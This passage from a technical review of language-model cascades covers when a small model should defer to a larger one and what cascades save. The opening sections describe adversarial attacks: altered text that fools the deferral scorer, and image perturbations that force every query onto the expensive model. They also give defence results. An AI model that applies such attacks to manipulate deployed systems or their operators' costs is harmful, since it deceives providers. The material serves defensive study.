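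In one configuration, the scoring model's decisions about whether to defer were correct 86.5% of the time before the attack and 18% of the time afterwards. The cascade's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%, while the large model on its own fell only from 76% to 63% on the same altered inputs. The attack targeted the small model and the scoring model, so these results don't show how well the large model would resist an attack aimed at it.

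Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that a cascade makes more errors than its largest model, even without an attack. They assume that the large model is at least as accurate as the small one on the inputs that the small one keeps. This assumption doesn't always hold, because in the configuration just described, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large model before the attack.

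Attackers without access did less damage, but still a lot. Text prepared against one cascade lowered the accuracy of cascades built from other open models by 36% to 55%. In cascades of commercial models available only through their providers' services, accuracy fell from 91–94% to about 75%. These cascades also became cheaper to run, so an operator who monitored only spending would not have noticed a problem.

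Defences recovered part of the lost accuracy. On the headlines, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the attacker's text raised accuracy from 23% to 29%. Three filters that detect unnatural text raised it to between 41.5% and 50%, still far below the original 78%. Stricter filters also interfered with a larger share of ordinary inputs. A filter for unusually short tokens stopped about 80% of attacks at its strictest setting but interfered with 45.5% of ordinary inputs. A filter for odd patterns of characters stopped about a quarter of attacks and interfered with only 6.5% of ordinary inputs.

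### Getting the large model's answers for the small model's price

Some attackers want the cascade to answer correctly. A customer may want the large model to answer every question, while the provider wants to use it only for hard ones. *FORCED DEFERRAL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in cascades that answer questions about pictures. The attacker can read the small model's token probabilities while preparing the attack, but doesn't know which confidence score or threshold the provider uses. The attacker prepares one alteration and adds it to every picture, leaving the content clear enough for the large model.

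The attack lowered three different scores at once. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the average probability that a small Gemma model assigned to its answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. A score based on the probabilities of all the words in its reply fell from 0.86 to 0.49, and agreement between repeated samples fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Switching to another of these scores would not have protected the provider. In most tests, nearly every question went to the large model, even at thresholds that would normally send it only a small share.

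With a threshold that normally defers 10% of questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 55% on MMMU and from 75% to 87% on a set of school science questions. A provider who monitors only accuracy would see this as an improvement. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large model costs 10. At a 10% deferral rate, a question costs 2 units on average (1 + 10% of 10). If every question is deferred, each one costs 11 units, which is more than using the large model alone.

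Liu and colleagues tried to counter the attack by compressing the pictures, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression worked best, but none of the three brought deferral back to normal. The researchers suggest that an attacker could prepare the alteration on a related model. In their main experiments, however, they prepared it on the cascade's own small model, so the attack may be weaker against a provider who keeps that model private.

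Sun and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of deferral, which should reveal an attack like this one. A provider could also limit how many questions from each account go to the large model. That would cap the cost however low the scores go, although some customers with hard questions would get worse answers.

### What a certified score can promise

Certified methods are meant to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences by proving that no alteration of a specified kind can change the output by more than a certain amount. Suppose somebody proved that swapping up to three words can change the comment filter's probability of "toxic" by at most 0.10. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter publishes a comment as "benign" only if its probability of "toxic" is 0.25 or lower. An insult altered in this way could get through only if its original probability of "toxic" was 0.35 or lower.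 An insult that started at 0.60 might go to a moderator, but these swaps could not get it published as benign.

Obadinma and Zhu mention work by Emde and colleagues that applies certified guarantees to attacks on confidence. Their work covers scores computed from a network's outputs, not confidence that a model states in words.

The figures that Tramèr collected for image classifiers show how much less accurate a classifier with a guarantee can be. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels, the best certified classifier he listed was provably right on 39% of small photographs. A classifier trained to resist attacks, but without a guarantee, got about 79% right under the strongest attacks tried. A certified detector was provably safe on 37% of photographs against changes twice as large, up to 8 levels, almost exactly as the theorem predicts. These results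 date from 2021 or earlier, and certified methods may have improved since.

For text, Wang and colleagues list certified defences from 2019 and 2020, including some against swapped words or characters. A certified defence's guarantee covers only the changes it specifies. A guarantee for swapped words would not apply to the attacks on cascades described above, which add new text, or to an attacker who rewrites the whole comment. The guarantee also can't correct the filter's ordinary mistakes. If the filter already labels an insult "benign" with a score of .95, the insult gets published without any attack.

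## When should a small model pass an input to a larger one?

A small model should pass an input to a larger one when the larger model is more likely to get it right, by enough to justify the extra computation. Most cascades can't measure that directly, so they defer whenever the small model's confidence score is below a threshold. This works well if the larger model is about equally reliable on every input, but it wastes computation if the inputs that are hard for the small model are just as hard for the larger one.

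### The best rule for two models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule. Say an error costs 1 and running the larger model costs c. On a given input, the small model has a probability p_S of being right and the larger model has a probability p_L. Keeping the small model's answer costs 1 − p_S on average, and deferring costs 1 − p_L + c. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

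p_L − p_S > c

The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so applying this rule to every input gives the lowest total cost. Suppose c is 0.05. If the small model has a 70% chance of labelling a comment correctly and the larger model has a 90% chance, the system should defer. If the chances are 55% and 57%, the system should keep the small model's label, even though that label is less likely to be correct than the small model's label in the first case.

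If an operator has a limit on the number of calls to the larger model instead of a price for each call, the best strategy is to defer the inputs with the largest p_L − p_S until the limit is reached.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and running the larger model on every input to get its confidence would remove the computational saving that the cascade is meant to provide. Hao and colleagues' routing by two calibrated scores instead estimates the difference between the probabilities in advance for groups of inputs. An ordinary cascade uses only the small model's confidence and leaves out p_L.

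### When the small model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that ignoring p_L does no harm if p_S and p_S − p_L rank the inputs in the same order. Both rules then defer the same inputs at any given deferral rate, so they have the same trade-off between accuracy and compute.

In the simplest case, the larger model has the same chance of being right on every input. If it is never wrong, the best rule is Chow's rule for abstaining, with the larger model in place of the human moderator. The confidence rule also defers inputs in the right order when the larger model's reliability varies, as long as its advantage over the small model shrinks as the small model's chance of being right grows. For example, if the small model is right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time on three groups of inputs and the larger model is right 85%, 92% and 97% of the time, the larger model's advantage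 is 25, 12 and 2 points.

Here is an invented case where it doesn't.

| Share of inputs | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The small model is right 79% of the time overall and the larger one 86%. Suppose the operator can defer only one input in five. The confidence rule defers the second group, where the small model is least sure, and accuracy stays at 79%. The best rule defers the first group and gains 7 points (20% of 35), which matches the larger model's accuracy with a fifth of the calls. Even deferring at random would gain 1.4 points. If the operator can defer two inputs in five, the confidence rule also reaches 86%, but with twice as many calls as necessary.

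Even if the small model's scores were perfectly calibrated, at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.95, the confidence rule would still select the wrong group.

### Where low confidence picks the wrong inputs

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations where this happens and tested each with image classifiers. They report accuracies only as curves, so the size of each effect is hard to state exactly.

The larger model may be a specialist that is good at only some of the inputs. In one experiment, the small model could recognise all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The larger model was trained on every photograph from 119 dog categories and on a varying share of the photographs from the other categories. When that share was 100%, the confidence rule, which uses only the small model's confidence, did about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidence. When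 the share was only 4% or 2%, the confidence rule kept passing the larger model photographs from the other categories, on which it was worse than the small model. Comparing both models' confidence gave significantly better results, but it requires running the larger model on every photograph.

Passing inputs to a larger model can lower accuracy when the small model is specialised for the task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to read reports of medical trials and classify an outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or neither. It had a macro-F1 of 0.940, compared with 0.863 for Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model with almost eight times as many parameters. Passing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma lowered the estimated accuracy at every deferral rate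 tested, so Li released a version that never defers.

**Noisy labels.** If the labels for some inputs are close to random, both models will do badly on them, so passing them to the larger model when the small model's confidence is low won't improve accuracy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Over a wide range of deferral rates, the confidence rule did worse than rules that take the larger model into account. It also did worse than one such rule on a dataset with naturally occurring label errors and a noise rate of 60%. The toxic-comment data probably has a milder form of this problem, because comments rated just above and just below 0.5 get opposite labels.

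**Distribution shift.** In the last experiment, some categories had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model's advantage was concentrated in the categories that were rare in training, and the confidence rule did not take this into account. The best alternative rule gained more from passing images in these categories to the larger model as the number of rare categories increased.

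### Checking that deferral helps

An operator can check for these problems by running both models on a few hundred labelled inputs. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tests cascades for scoring students' work, gives two conditions to look for. The small model should do worse on the inputs it defers than on those it keeps, and the larger model should do better than the small one on the deferred inputs.

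Both conditions held in that test. The small GPT model's agreement with human scorers, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.87 on the answers it kept and 0.50 on those it deferred. On deferred answers, the larger model raised kappa by 0.17 to 0.26, depending on the model family.

The larger model's overall accuracy does not reliably predict whether passing it an input will help. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that start with the most accurate model and defer to less accurate ones. For three types of hallucination, deferring 20% to 30% of the answers worked best. For another type, deferring any answers lowered accuracy.

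The same labelled inputs show how much any deferral rule could achieve. A cascade can beat the larger model only on inputs that the small model gets right and the larger one gets wrong. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) recommends counting these inputs before testing any scores. If there are very few, a cascade can still save money, but it can't be much more accurate than always using the larger model.

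### Learning when to defer

A developer can train a separate rule to predict where the larger model will help. Jitkrittum and colleagues' main version works like this.

1. Run both models on labelled examples that neither trained on.
2. Give each example a target of +1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the small one is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong.
3. Train a small network to predict the target from the small model's output.
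4. In use, defer when the prediction is above c.

The average target for inputs of a given kind is p_L − p_S, so the network estimates the quantity that the best rule uses. The larger model runs on every example during training, but afterwards only on deferred inputs.

The network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units, and trained in minutes on 5,000 or 10,000 held-out images. Its inputs were the small model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of its probabilities and its predicted label. The label helps because it can show that an image is probably in the larger model's speciality. A larger model that specialises in dogs is likely to help when the small model's probability is split between two breeds of dog, but not when it is split between two kinds of boat.

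Another version predicts the larger model's top probability and compares it with the small model's. This can fail when the larger model is a specialist. The dog classifier, for example, was sometimes very confident about photographs that contained no dog. It is safer to train on whether the larger model was right, or on the probability it gave to the correct label.

Learned rules did better than the confidence rule in all three problem situations. In the ordinary versions of the same tests, without a specialist, noise or a shift, they gained little or nothing. There are also reasons why a learned rule may fail to help:

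- If the larger model's mistakes are unpredictable, the network can only predict its average accuracy, which leads back to the confidence rule.
- The network can overfit. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other photographs, the learned rule did well on its own training examples but failed on new images.

For a filter with two labels, the small model's probabilities amount to a single number, so a rule that uses only those probabilities has very little information. It could learn that comments scored 0.52 are rarely worth deferring while comments scored 0.65 often are. But it couldn't distinguish a sarcastic comment from a borderline one with the same score and label unless it also took the text or the model's activations as input.

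*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) uses the small model's activations and a prediction of the larger model's confidence to decide when to defer. This method deferred up to 42.5% fewer inputs than using the maximum-probability score. The models in each cascade came from the same family, so the method may work less well when the two models are very different.

*Gatekeeper* (2025) trains the small model itself to give its answer a high probability when it is right and to spread probability almost evenly across the possible answers when it is wrong. The method needs no separate rule, but it improves only the estimate of p_S.

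Learned rules have had only a modest advantage with newer language models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. It compared training the rule to predict whether the current model is right with training it to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, which is the target in Jitkrittum and colleagues' main version.

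When the rule's input was a numerical summary of the question and answer, training on the difference raised the cascade's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and had no effect on MMLU. When the input was a few token-probability scores, the gain was at most 0.6 points. The best rule trained on the difference was between 0.4 points worse and 0.7 points better than the best untrained score, depending on the benchmark.

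One reason may be that it is hard to predict which questions deferral will help with. The rules trained to do this from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.53 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

### A score that measures difficulty helps less

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score improves on deferring the same number of inputs at random. For two models with overall accuracies S (small) and L (larger), the gain in accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%, is

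gain = S(1 − S)(AUROC_S − 0.5) − L(1 − L)(AUROC_L − 0.5)

AUROC_S measures how well the small model's score separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC_L measures how well the same score does this for the larger model's answers. The formula works because the small model defers a low-scoring input at most possible thresholds and a high-scoring input at only a few. The average gain therefore depends only on how strongly each model's correctness varies with the input's rank by score.

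In the invented example from earlier, AUROC_S and AUROC_L are both about 0.80 if scores vary randomly within each group. The first part of the formula is 0.79 × 0.21 × 0.30, or 5.0 points, and the second is 0.86 × 0.14 × 0.30, or 3.6 points. The confidence rule therefore beats random deferral by only 1.4 points on average, while the best rule beats it by 2.8. If the score contained no information about the larger model's answers, the confidence rule would gain the full 5.0 points.

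A good AUROC for the small model's own answers is therefore not enough. If the score is low mainly because a question is hard for every model, AUROC_L is high too, and the two parts largely cancel out. This is a concern for LM-TOAST, whose true-or-false score worked nearly as well when the model saw the text without its own prediction.

To test the effect, Bouchard simulated scores for the small model's answers, all with an AUROC of about 0.90. Some scores depended only on whether that model was right, while others also depended on how many of the other seven models got the question wrong. The table shows the results for cascades of at most two models, with gains in percentage points. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

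| Weight on shared difficulty | MMLU, AUROC_L | MMLU, gain | MATH, AUROC_L | MATH, gain | SimpleQA, AUROC_L | SimpleQA, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| Half | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| Highest possible | 0.89 | 1.3 | 0.93 | −0.7 | 0.81 | −1.6 |

In the bottom row, deferring by score is worse than deferring at random on two of the three benchmarks, even though the score is excellent at detecting the small model's mistakes. This can happen when the small model is nearly always wrong. On SimpleQA, for example, Llama 3.1-8B gets 4% of the questions right and GPT-4o gets 38%. With an AUROC_S of 0.90, the first part of the formula is only 1.7 points, and an AUROC_L of only 0.60 would subtract 2.4 points. Nearly every question should go to GPT-4o, but those with low scores are the ones that GPT-4o is also likely to get wrong.

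Real scores show the same pattern. On MMLU, a score based on how concentrated the token probabilities are had an AUROC of 0.80 for the small model's answers and 0.68 for the larger model's, and it gained 2.3 points over random deferral. On MATH, a similar score had AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.686 and gained only 0.3 points. Bouchard uses the formula to help explain why cascades with more than two models rarely beat the best pair.

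The formula averages over all deferral rates, so a score can do better or worse than that average at the rate an operator uses. It also compares rules that defer equally often, but those rules may not cost the same if hard questions lead to longer answers.

Pishehvar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at difficulty directly. Deferral helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model already gets the easy ones right and both models get the hardest ones wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. Ranking questions by this number predicted where deferral helps barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.522.

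Semantic entropy, the score based on repeated answers, did much better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's mistakes, and beat random deferral by up to nine points. It also did well on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations worked almost exactly as well. The researchers therefore recommend always comparing a deferral score with a simple measure of difficulty. On PopQA, which includes questions about obscure people and places, both models often lacked the knowledge, so deferring was the wrong remedy whatever the score.

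Sampling also makes the score expensive to compute. With ten samples per question and a 10% deferral rate, the cascade is cheaper than using the larger model for every question only if the larger model costs more than 11 times as much per answer as the small one.

### Why longer answers are harder to score

When the small model's answer has several tokens, the system has to combine their probabilities into one score, and the usual methods produce scores that depend on the answer's length. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Model Cascades* using FLAN-T5, an older family of Google models.

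Adding the log-probabilities of the tokens is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so it has the same bias against long answers, and the system passes too many of them to the larger model. Length is somewhat informative, since the small model's longest translations were often bad because they kept repeating the same phrase. But the sum gives length too much weight.

Averaging the log-probabilities has the opposite problem. In translation, later tokens were more predictable than early ones, so longer answers had higher averages and the system deferred too many short ones. Both methods can also hide a single low-probability token, which may be the name or date that answers the question.

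Gupta and colleagues instead sorted the token probabilities and used the value at a chosen point in the list, called a quantile. The lowest probability (quantile 0) picked out translations with repetitions and unknown characters. Quantile 0.8, near the top of the list, picked out short, uncertain ones. No single quantile was best on every task, so they trained a network on 20 quantiles plus the sum and average. They trained it to predict whether only the larger model was right or, for translation, how much better the larger model's translation was.

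The table shows the percentage change from random deferral in the area under the deferral curve, which is the cascade's average quality over all deferral rates. The cascade passes inputs from FLAN-T5 Base to FLAN-T5 Large.

| Score | MNLI | TriviaQA | German to French | Swahili questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.6% | −13.1% | 0.0% | +9.7% |
| Average | −0.3% | +3.6% | +0.5% | −5.2% |
| Quantile 0 | −2.0% | −13.1% | +0.3% | +7.1% |
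| Quantile 0.8 | +7.3% | +2.4% | +2.8% | −9.7% |
| Learned rule | +10.4% | +15.5% | +3.6% | +5.2% |

The learned rule was the most consistent, but not always the best. Across 17 datasets, it beat both the sum and the average on nine, tied with the better of them on two and did worse on six, usually by a small margin. The percentage improvements are relative to random deferral, so some are small in absolute terms. On TriviaQA, random deferral had an average accuracy of only about 8%, so the 15.5% improvement is little more than one percentage point. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the 10.4% improvement is almost seven points.

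Length matters even on MNLI, a classification task, because the model writes its label as text and the labels vary in length, averaging 1.9 tokens. On two tasks where every label is a single token, the sum, the average and all the quantiles necessarily gave identical results. A developer building a classifier can therefore avoid the problem by choosing single-token labels, as in the comment filter.

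The learned rule may also do well on MNLI partly because it can use the label the small model chose. Dividing the sum by the average gives the number of tokens, which can reveal that label. If the small model is unreliable on one label and the larger model isn't, the small model's choice of that label is itself a good reason to defer. This could help explain why the learned rule had an AUROC of 0.86 for finding the inputs where deferral helps, compared with 0.46 for the sum and 0.53 for the average.

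Adding the small model's own activations to the rule's input raised that AUROC to 0.92, and adding information from the larger model's first decoder layer raised it further to 0.95. With both additions, the improvement over random deferral on MNLI rose from 10.4% to 12.2%. The gain was smaller for translation, where the first token contains little of the answer. Running only the first part of the larger model takes less computation than running all of it, but Gupta and colleagues warn that it can still take a fair amount. In FLAN-T5, the decoder needs the output of the encoder, which reads the input, so the larger model has to process the whole input before the system decides whether to defer to it.

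In Bouchard's results with newer models, the best way to combine token probabilities also depended on the task. Using the lowest token probability instead of the length-adjusted average improved cascades by 0.5 points on TriviaQA but worsened them by 0.8 points on programming problems.

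## How much do cascades save?

A cascade can cost a small fraction of what its largest model would cost alone. The biggest published savings, of up to 98%, are measured against sending every query to the expensive model, and come from tasks on which a cheap model does almost as well. A cascade has a much smaller advantage over the best single model available for the same money, and a well-trained small model can make the large one hard to justify.

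### Adding up the cost

Suppose the large model costs 1 unit per input and the small model costs s. Every input goes through the small model and a share d goes on to the large one, so the average cost per input is

s + d

The cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything only if d is below 1 − s. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and the cascade defers 30% of inputs, it costs 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 times as much as the large model alone, a saving of 60%. If it defers everything, as it may under the attacks described earlier, it costs 1.1 times as much.

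Once the small model is fairly cheap, d affects the total much more than s does. In this example, replacing the small model with one that costs a hundredth as much as the large model lowers the total from 0.40 to 0.31 if d stays at 30%. But a cheaper model usually makes more mistakes. If the system then has to defer 40% of inputs to stay as accurate, the total rises to 0.41, slightly more than with the original small model.

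Anything else that runs on every input, such as a separate model that scores the answers, adds to s. With three models, the cost is s₁ + d₁s₂ + d₂, where d₁ is the share of inputs that reach the middle model and d₂ is the share that reach the last one.

Some papers use (1 − d)s + d instead, which leaves out the cost of running the small model on the deferred inputs. That formula is right for a router, which picks a model before running any of them, but it underestimates the cost of a cascade. In the example, it gives 0.37 instead of 0.40. The error is s × d, so it matters most when the models are close in price.

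### Early savings of 89% and 98%

In *Model Cascading*, Varshney and Baral (2022) built cascades from language models of different sizes. On QQP, a duplicate-question dataset, a cascade of three models matched the accuracy of the largest with 11.07% of its computation. If that figure counts every model's runs, at most 11% of the question pairs could have reached the largest model. On CB, a small natural language inference dataset, the cascade was 2.18% more accurate than the largest model. Varshney and Baral measured the savings on curves of accuracy against computation, which show how much computation a well-chosen threshold can save.

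The best-known figure comes from *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which built cascades from 12 commercial models from five providers, at March 2023 prices. The confidence score comes from a separate model, DistilBERT, a much smaller text model trained to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is right. The system learned from labelled examples which models to use, in what order and with what thresholds, to maximise accuracy within a budget.

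The main example in *FrugalGPT* is classifying 10,000 financial headlines by what they imply about the price of gold. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the system learned to query GPT-J first, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. It was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 alone. According to the paper's 2024 version, 33.7% of the headlines reached J1-Large and 16.6% reached GPT-4. By the formula above, the total is about 0.20 of the cost of GPT-4 alone, of which GPT-4 accounts for 0.166 and everything else for about 0.03.

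The 98% saving is also for the headlines, where the cascade was at least as accurate as GPT-4. Because it cost 2% as much as GPT-4, no more than about 2% of the headlines can have gone to GPT-4, and cheaper models must have answered the rest. This was possible because those models were good at the task and very cheap. GPT-J's price per input token, for example, was 1/150 of GPT-4's.

In a comparison in the 2024 version, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to 87% of the headlines. Llama did better on 5% and GPT-4 Turbo on 8%, so GPT-4 Turbo was about 3 points more accurate. The paper lists GPT-4 Turbo's input price as $300 per 10 million tokens, against $8.80 for Llama. Switching from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama for every headline, without a cascade, would therefore cut the cost of input by 97% and lose about 3 points of accuracy. A cascade can recover those points, and perhaps add a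 few more from the headlines that only Llama gets right, but most of the saving comes from the difference in price.

The 98% figure also excludes setup costs. Someone has to label the training examples and run the candidate models on them to see which models answer correctly. A company with millions of inputs would soon recover that cost, but one with a few thousand might not. The training and test headlines came from a random split of the same dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the scoring model would work on a different kind of news.

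### Why LM-TOAST's cascade results show little about cost

Chen and colleagues tested LM-TOAST in a cascade of T5-small and T5-base. LM-TOAST had the highest figure on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Plain score | Temperature scaling | LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88.24 | 88.37 | 89.50 |
| Civil Comments | 86.55 | 86.60 | 88.54 |
| MNLI | 81.96 | 82.21 | 83.93 |

These figures are the cascade's accuracy averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average doesn't account for how many inputs the cascade defers, so a confidence score that is lower overall looks better because more inputs fall below each threshold and are deferred.

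Suppose a small model is right 80% of the time and a large one 90%. The small model's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and are unrelated to whether its answers are right. At thresholds below 0.5, the cascade defers nothing and its accuracy is 80%. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, accuracy climbs steadily to 90%, so the average over all thresholds is 82.5%. Halving every score keeps the scores in the same order, so the cascade is as accurate as before at any given deferral rate, but the average rises to 86.25%. Setting every score to zero would send everything to the large model and raise the average to 90%, the highest figure in this example.

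The results for temperature scaling confirm this flaw in the measure. Temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores on Civil Comments, which has two labels, yet the figure rises from 86.55 to 86.60. LM-TOAST lowers scores much more, because half of the examples it learns from are wrong predictions. Some of its gain may be real, since it also raised the AUROC on these three datasets by 0.7 to 1.7 points. A plot of accuracy against the share of inputs deferred would separate any real gain from the effect of lower scores, but Chen and colleagues report neither deferral rates nor costs.

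LM-TOAST also increases the small model's computation, because T5-small has to run a second time to answer the true-or-false question. T5-small has about 60 million parameters and T5-base about 220 million. If computation is proportional to size, s is 0.27 with the plain score, and the cascade saves computation as long as it defers less than 73% of inputs. With LM-TOAST, s is about 0.55 and the limit falls to 45%. The two methods could still be compared fairly at the same total computation, but LM-TOAST would then defer fewer inputs and would have to choose them better to compensate.

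### What the same budget buys without a cascade

Bouchard used a stricter baseline, the most accurate single model that fits the same budget. He tested 500 budgets, from the cost of the cheapest of eight models to that of the most accurate. For each budget, Bouchard used half of the questions to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to test them, then averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table gives the range over nine confidence scores, in percentage points of accuracy. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

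| Benchmark | Up to two models, compared with one | Up to three models, compared with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.3 to +3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA | +5.3 to +7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH | +2.1 to +3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
| SimpleQA | +6.2 to +8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | +4.7 to +7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

At the same cost, two-model cascades were more accurate than a single model on every benchmark and with every confidence score. These accuracy gains don't translate directly into a percentage saved.

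Part of a cascade's gain comes from mixing two models, whatever confidence score it uses. Suppose a small model costs 0.1 per question and is right 70% of the time, and a large one costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. With a budget of 0.55 per question, an operator who uses only one model can afford only the small one and gets 70% right. Sending a random half of the questions to each model uses the full budget and gets 80% right. A cascade can therefore get some of this benefit even if its score is useless. In Bouchard's simulations, scores that mostly reflected how hard a question was for every model did worse than random deferral on MATH, but two-model cascades still beat the best single model there.

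Allowing three, four or five models instead of two raised average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, and by at most 0.43 points. It can even lower accuracy, because there are more combinations to choose from and the one that does best on the first half of the questions may have done so by luck. When Bouchard removed this problem by choosing and testing on the same questions, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks, and at most 0.5 at nearly all budgets.

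Varshney and Baral had found that adding a model made their cascades more efficient, and FrugalGPT's experiments used three models throughout. The baselines may explain the difference. In Bouchard's tests, a third model had to improve on the best of the 28 possible pairs of eight models at each budget. Improving on a fixed pair is easier, because the new model may be a better choice than one of the first two. Bouchard points out that the FrugalGPT experiments didn't compare three models with the best pair.

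Better confidence scores could make longer cascades worthwhile. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.90, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four benchmarks. But the gain disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected how hard each question was for the other models. With real scores, the spacing of the models' prices made little difference. Bouchard tried nine price patterns for the six models between the cheapest and the most expensive, and a third model still didn't help on four of the five benchmarks.

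For operators who use more than two models, Bouchard derived a rule for setting the thresholds. At the best setting, a little more deferral raises accuracy by the same amount per unit of cost at every threshold. If the next dollar spent on deferral would fix three answers at the first threshold but only one at the second, the operator can fix more answers for the same money by deferring more at the first and less at the second. A search based on this rule came within 0.12 points of the result from trying every combination of thresholds.

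### Training the small model to defer less

Gatekeeper, the method that trains a small model to be unsure when it is wrong, tries to reduce the number of unnecessary deferrals. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, train the model to minimise

L = α L_right + (1 − α) L_wrong

L_right is the usual classification loss on the examples that the model currently gets right. L_wrong measures how far the model's label probabilities are from uniform on the examples it gets wrong. A low α puts more weight on making the model unsure about its mistakes. In text generation, the method applies the same loss to each token.

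The researchers tested Gatekeeper on image classifiers, on models that describe pictures, and on a cascade of Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They scored deferral on a scale where 0 is random and 1 means that the small model defers exactly the inputs it gets wrong. Gatekeeper raised this score about sevenfold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tenfold on the harder ARC-Challenge. Since the score can't exceed 1, the model without Gatekeeper must have scored 0.1 or below on ARC-Challenge, hardly better than random. Prompting the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, didn't meaningfully improve deferral.

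Training that improved deferral often lowered the small model's accuracy, especially at low α. Suppose the small model costs 0.2 per input and the large model costs 1. If the small model gets 80% of inputs right and defers only its mistakes, the cascade costs 0.4 per input. If training lowers its accuracy to 70%, the cascade has to defer 30% of inputs to correct every mistake, and the cost rises to 0.5 even though deferral is still perfect. Rabanser and colleagues' deferral score doesn't reflect this increase, because it compares each small model with the best that the same model could do. An operator should therefore compare the cascade's accuracy before and after training at the same total cost.

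They also assume that the small model makes every mistake that the large one makes. This was false for the headlines, where a cheaper model was right and GPT-4 was wrong about 6% of the time. If a small model is right on some inputs that the large one gets wrong, training it to concentrate on easy inputs could remove some of that advantage.

### Cascades of models that only classify

*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested cascades of prefill-only decision models, which read a text once and give every candidate label a probability without generating any text. One call costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a call to a text-generating model of the same size, so the cascade starts from a much lower cost.

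The main cascade had models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The table gives compute in units of one run of the smallest model. Running only the largest model takes about 11 units.

| Dataset | Smallest model's accuracy | Largest model's accuracy | Cost of matching the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.8% | 89.2% | 1.04 |
| SciQ | 95.9% | 99.2% | 1.80 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.0% | 78.2% | 5.43 |
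| ARC | 61.6% | 94.4% | 5.88 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.6% | 85.8% | 6.04 |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 74.4% | 6.25 |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 99.4% | never matched |

The cascade saved most where the accuracy gap between the largest and smallest models was narrowest. On AG News, it matched the largest model for about a tenth of the cost, but the smallest model alone was only 0.4 points behind. The rounded accuracies suggest a test set of 500 stories, in which case 0.4 points is two stories. On MMLU, where the largest model was 33 points better than the smallest, the cascade saved 43%.

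Even that is probably too high, because Li and Chen's cost formula for two models leaves out the cost of running the small model on the inputs it defers. They don't give a formula for three models. If they calculated those costs in the same way, if the middle model costs 5 units, and if every question that reaches the largest model has gone through both of the others, the cascade on MMLU actually costs between 8.3 and 9.4 units, a saving of 15% to 25%.

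Their results show that a larger model is a better use of computation than repeated runs of a small one. Averaging 32 runs of the smallest model, with the answer options in different orders, raised its accuracy on MMLU from 41.5% to 46.0%. A single run of the middle model got 72.4% right with roughly a sixth of the computation.

The quality of the confidence score varied between model families. For one family, deferring the least confident inputs beat random deferral by 2.0 to 7.2 points on five further datasets, but for another it didn't always do better than random. Li and Chen recommend checking the score for each model and dataset before using a cascade.

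### Estimates from Amazon's product data

Two studies by Amazon researchers use the company's own product data, so they are closer to commercial use than the benchmarks above. Both estimate costs from experiments rather than reporting what a running system spent.

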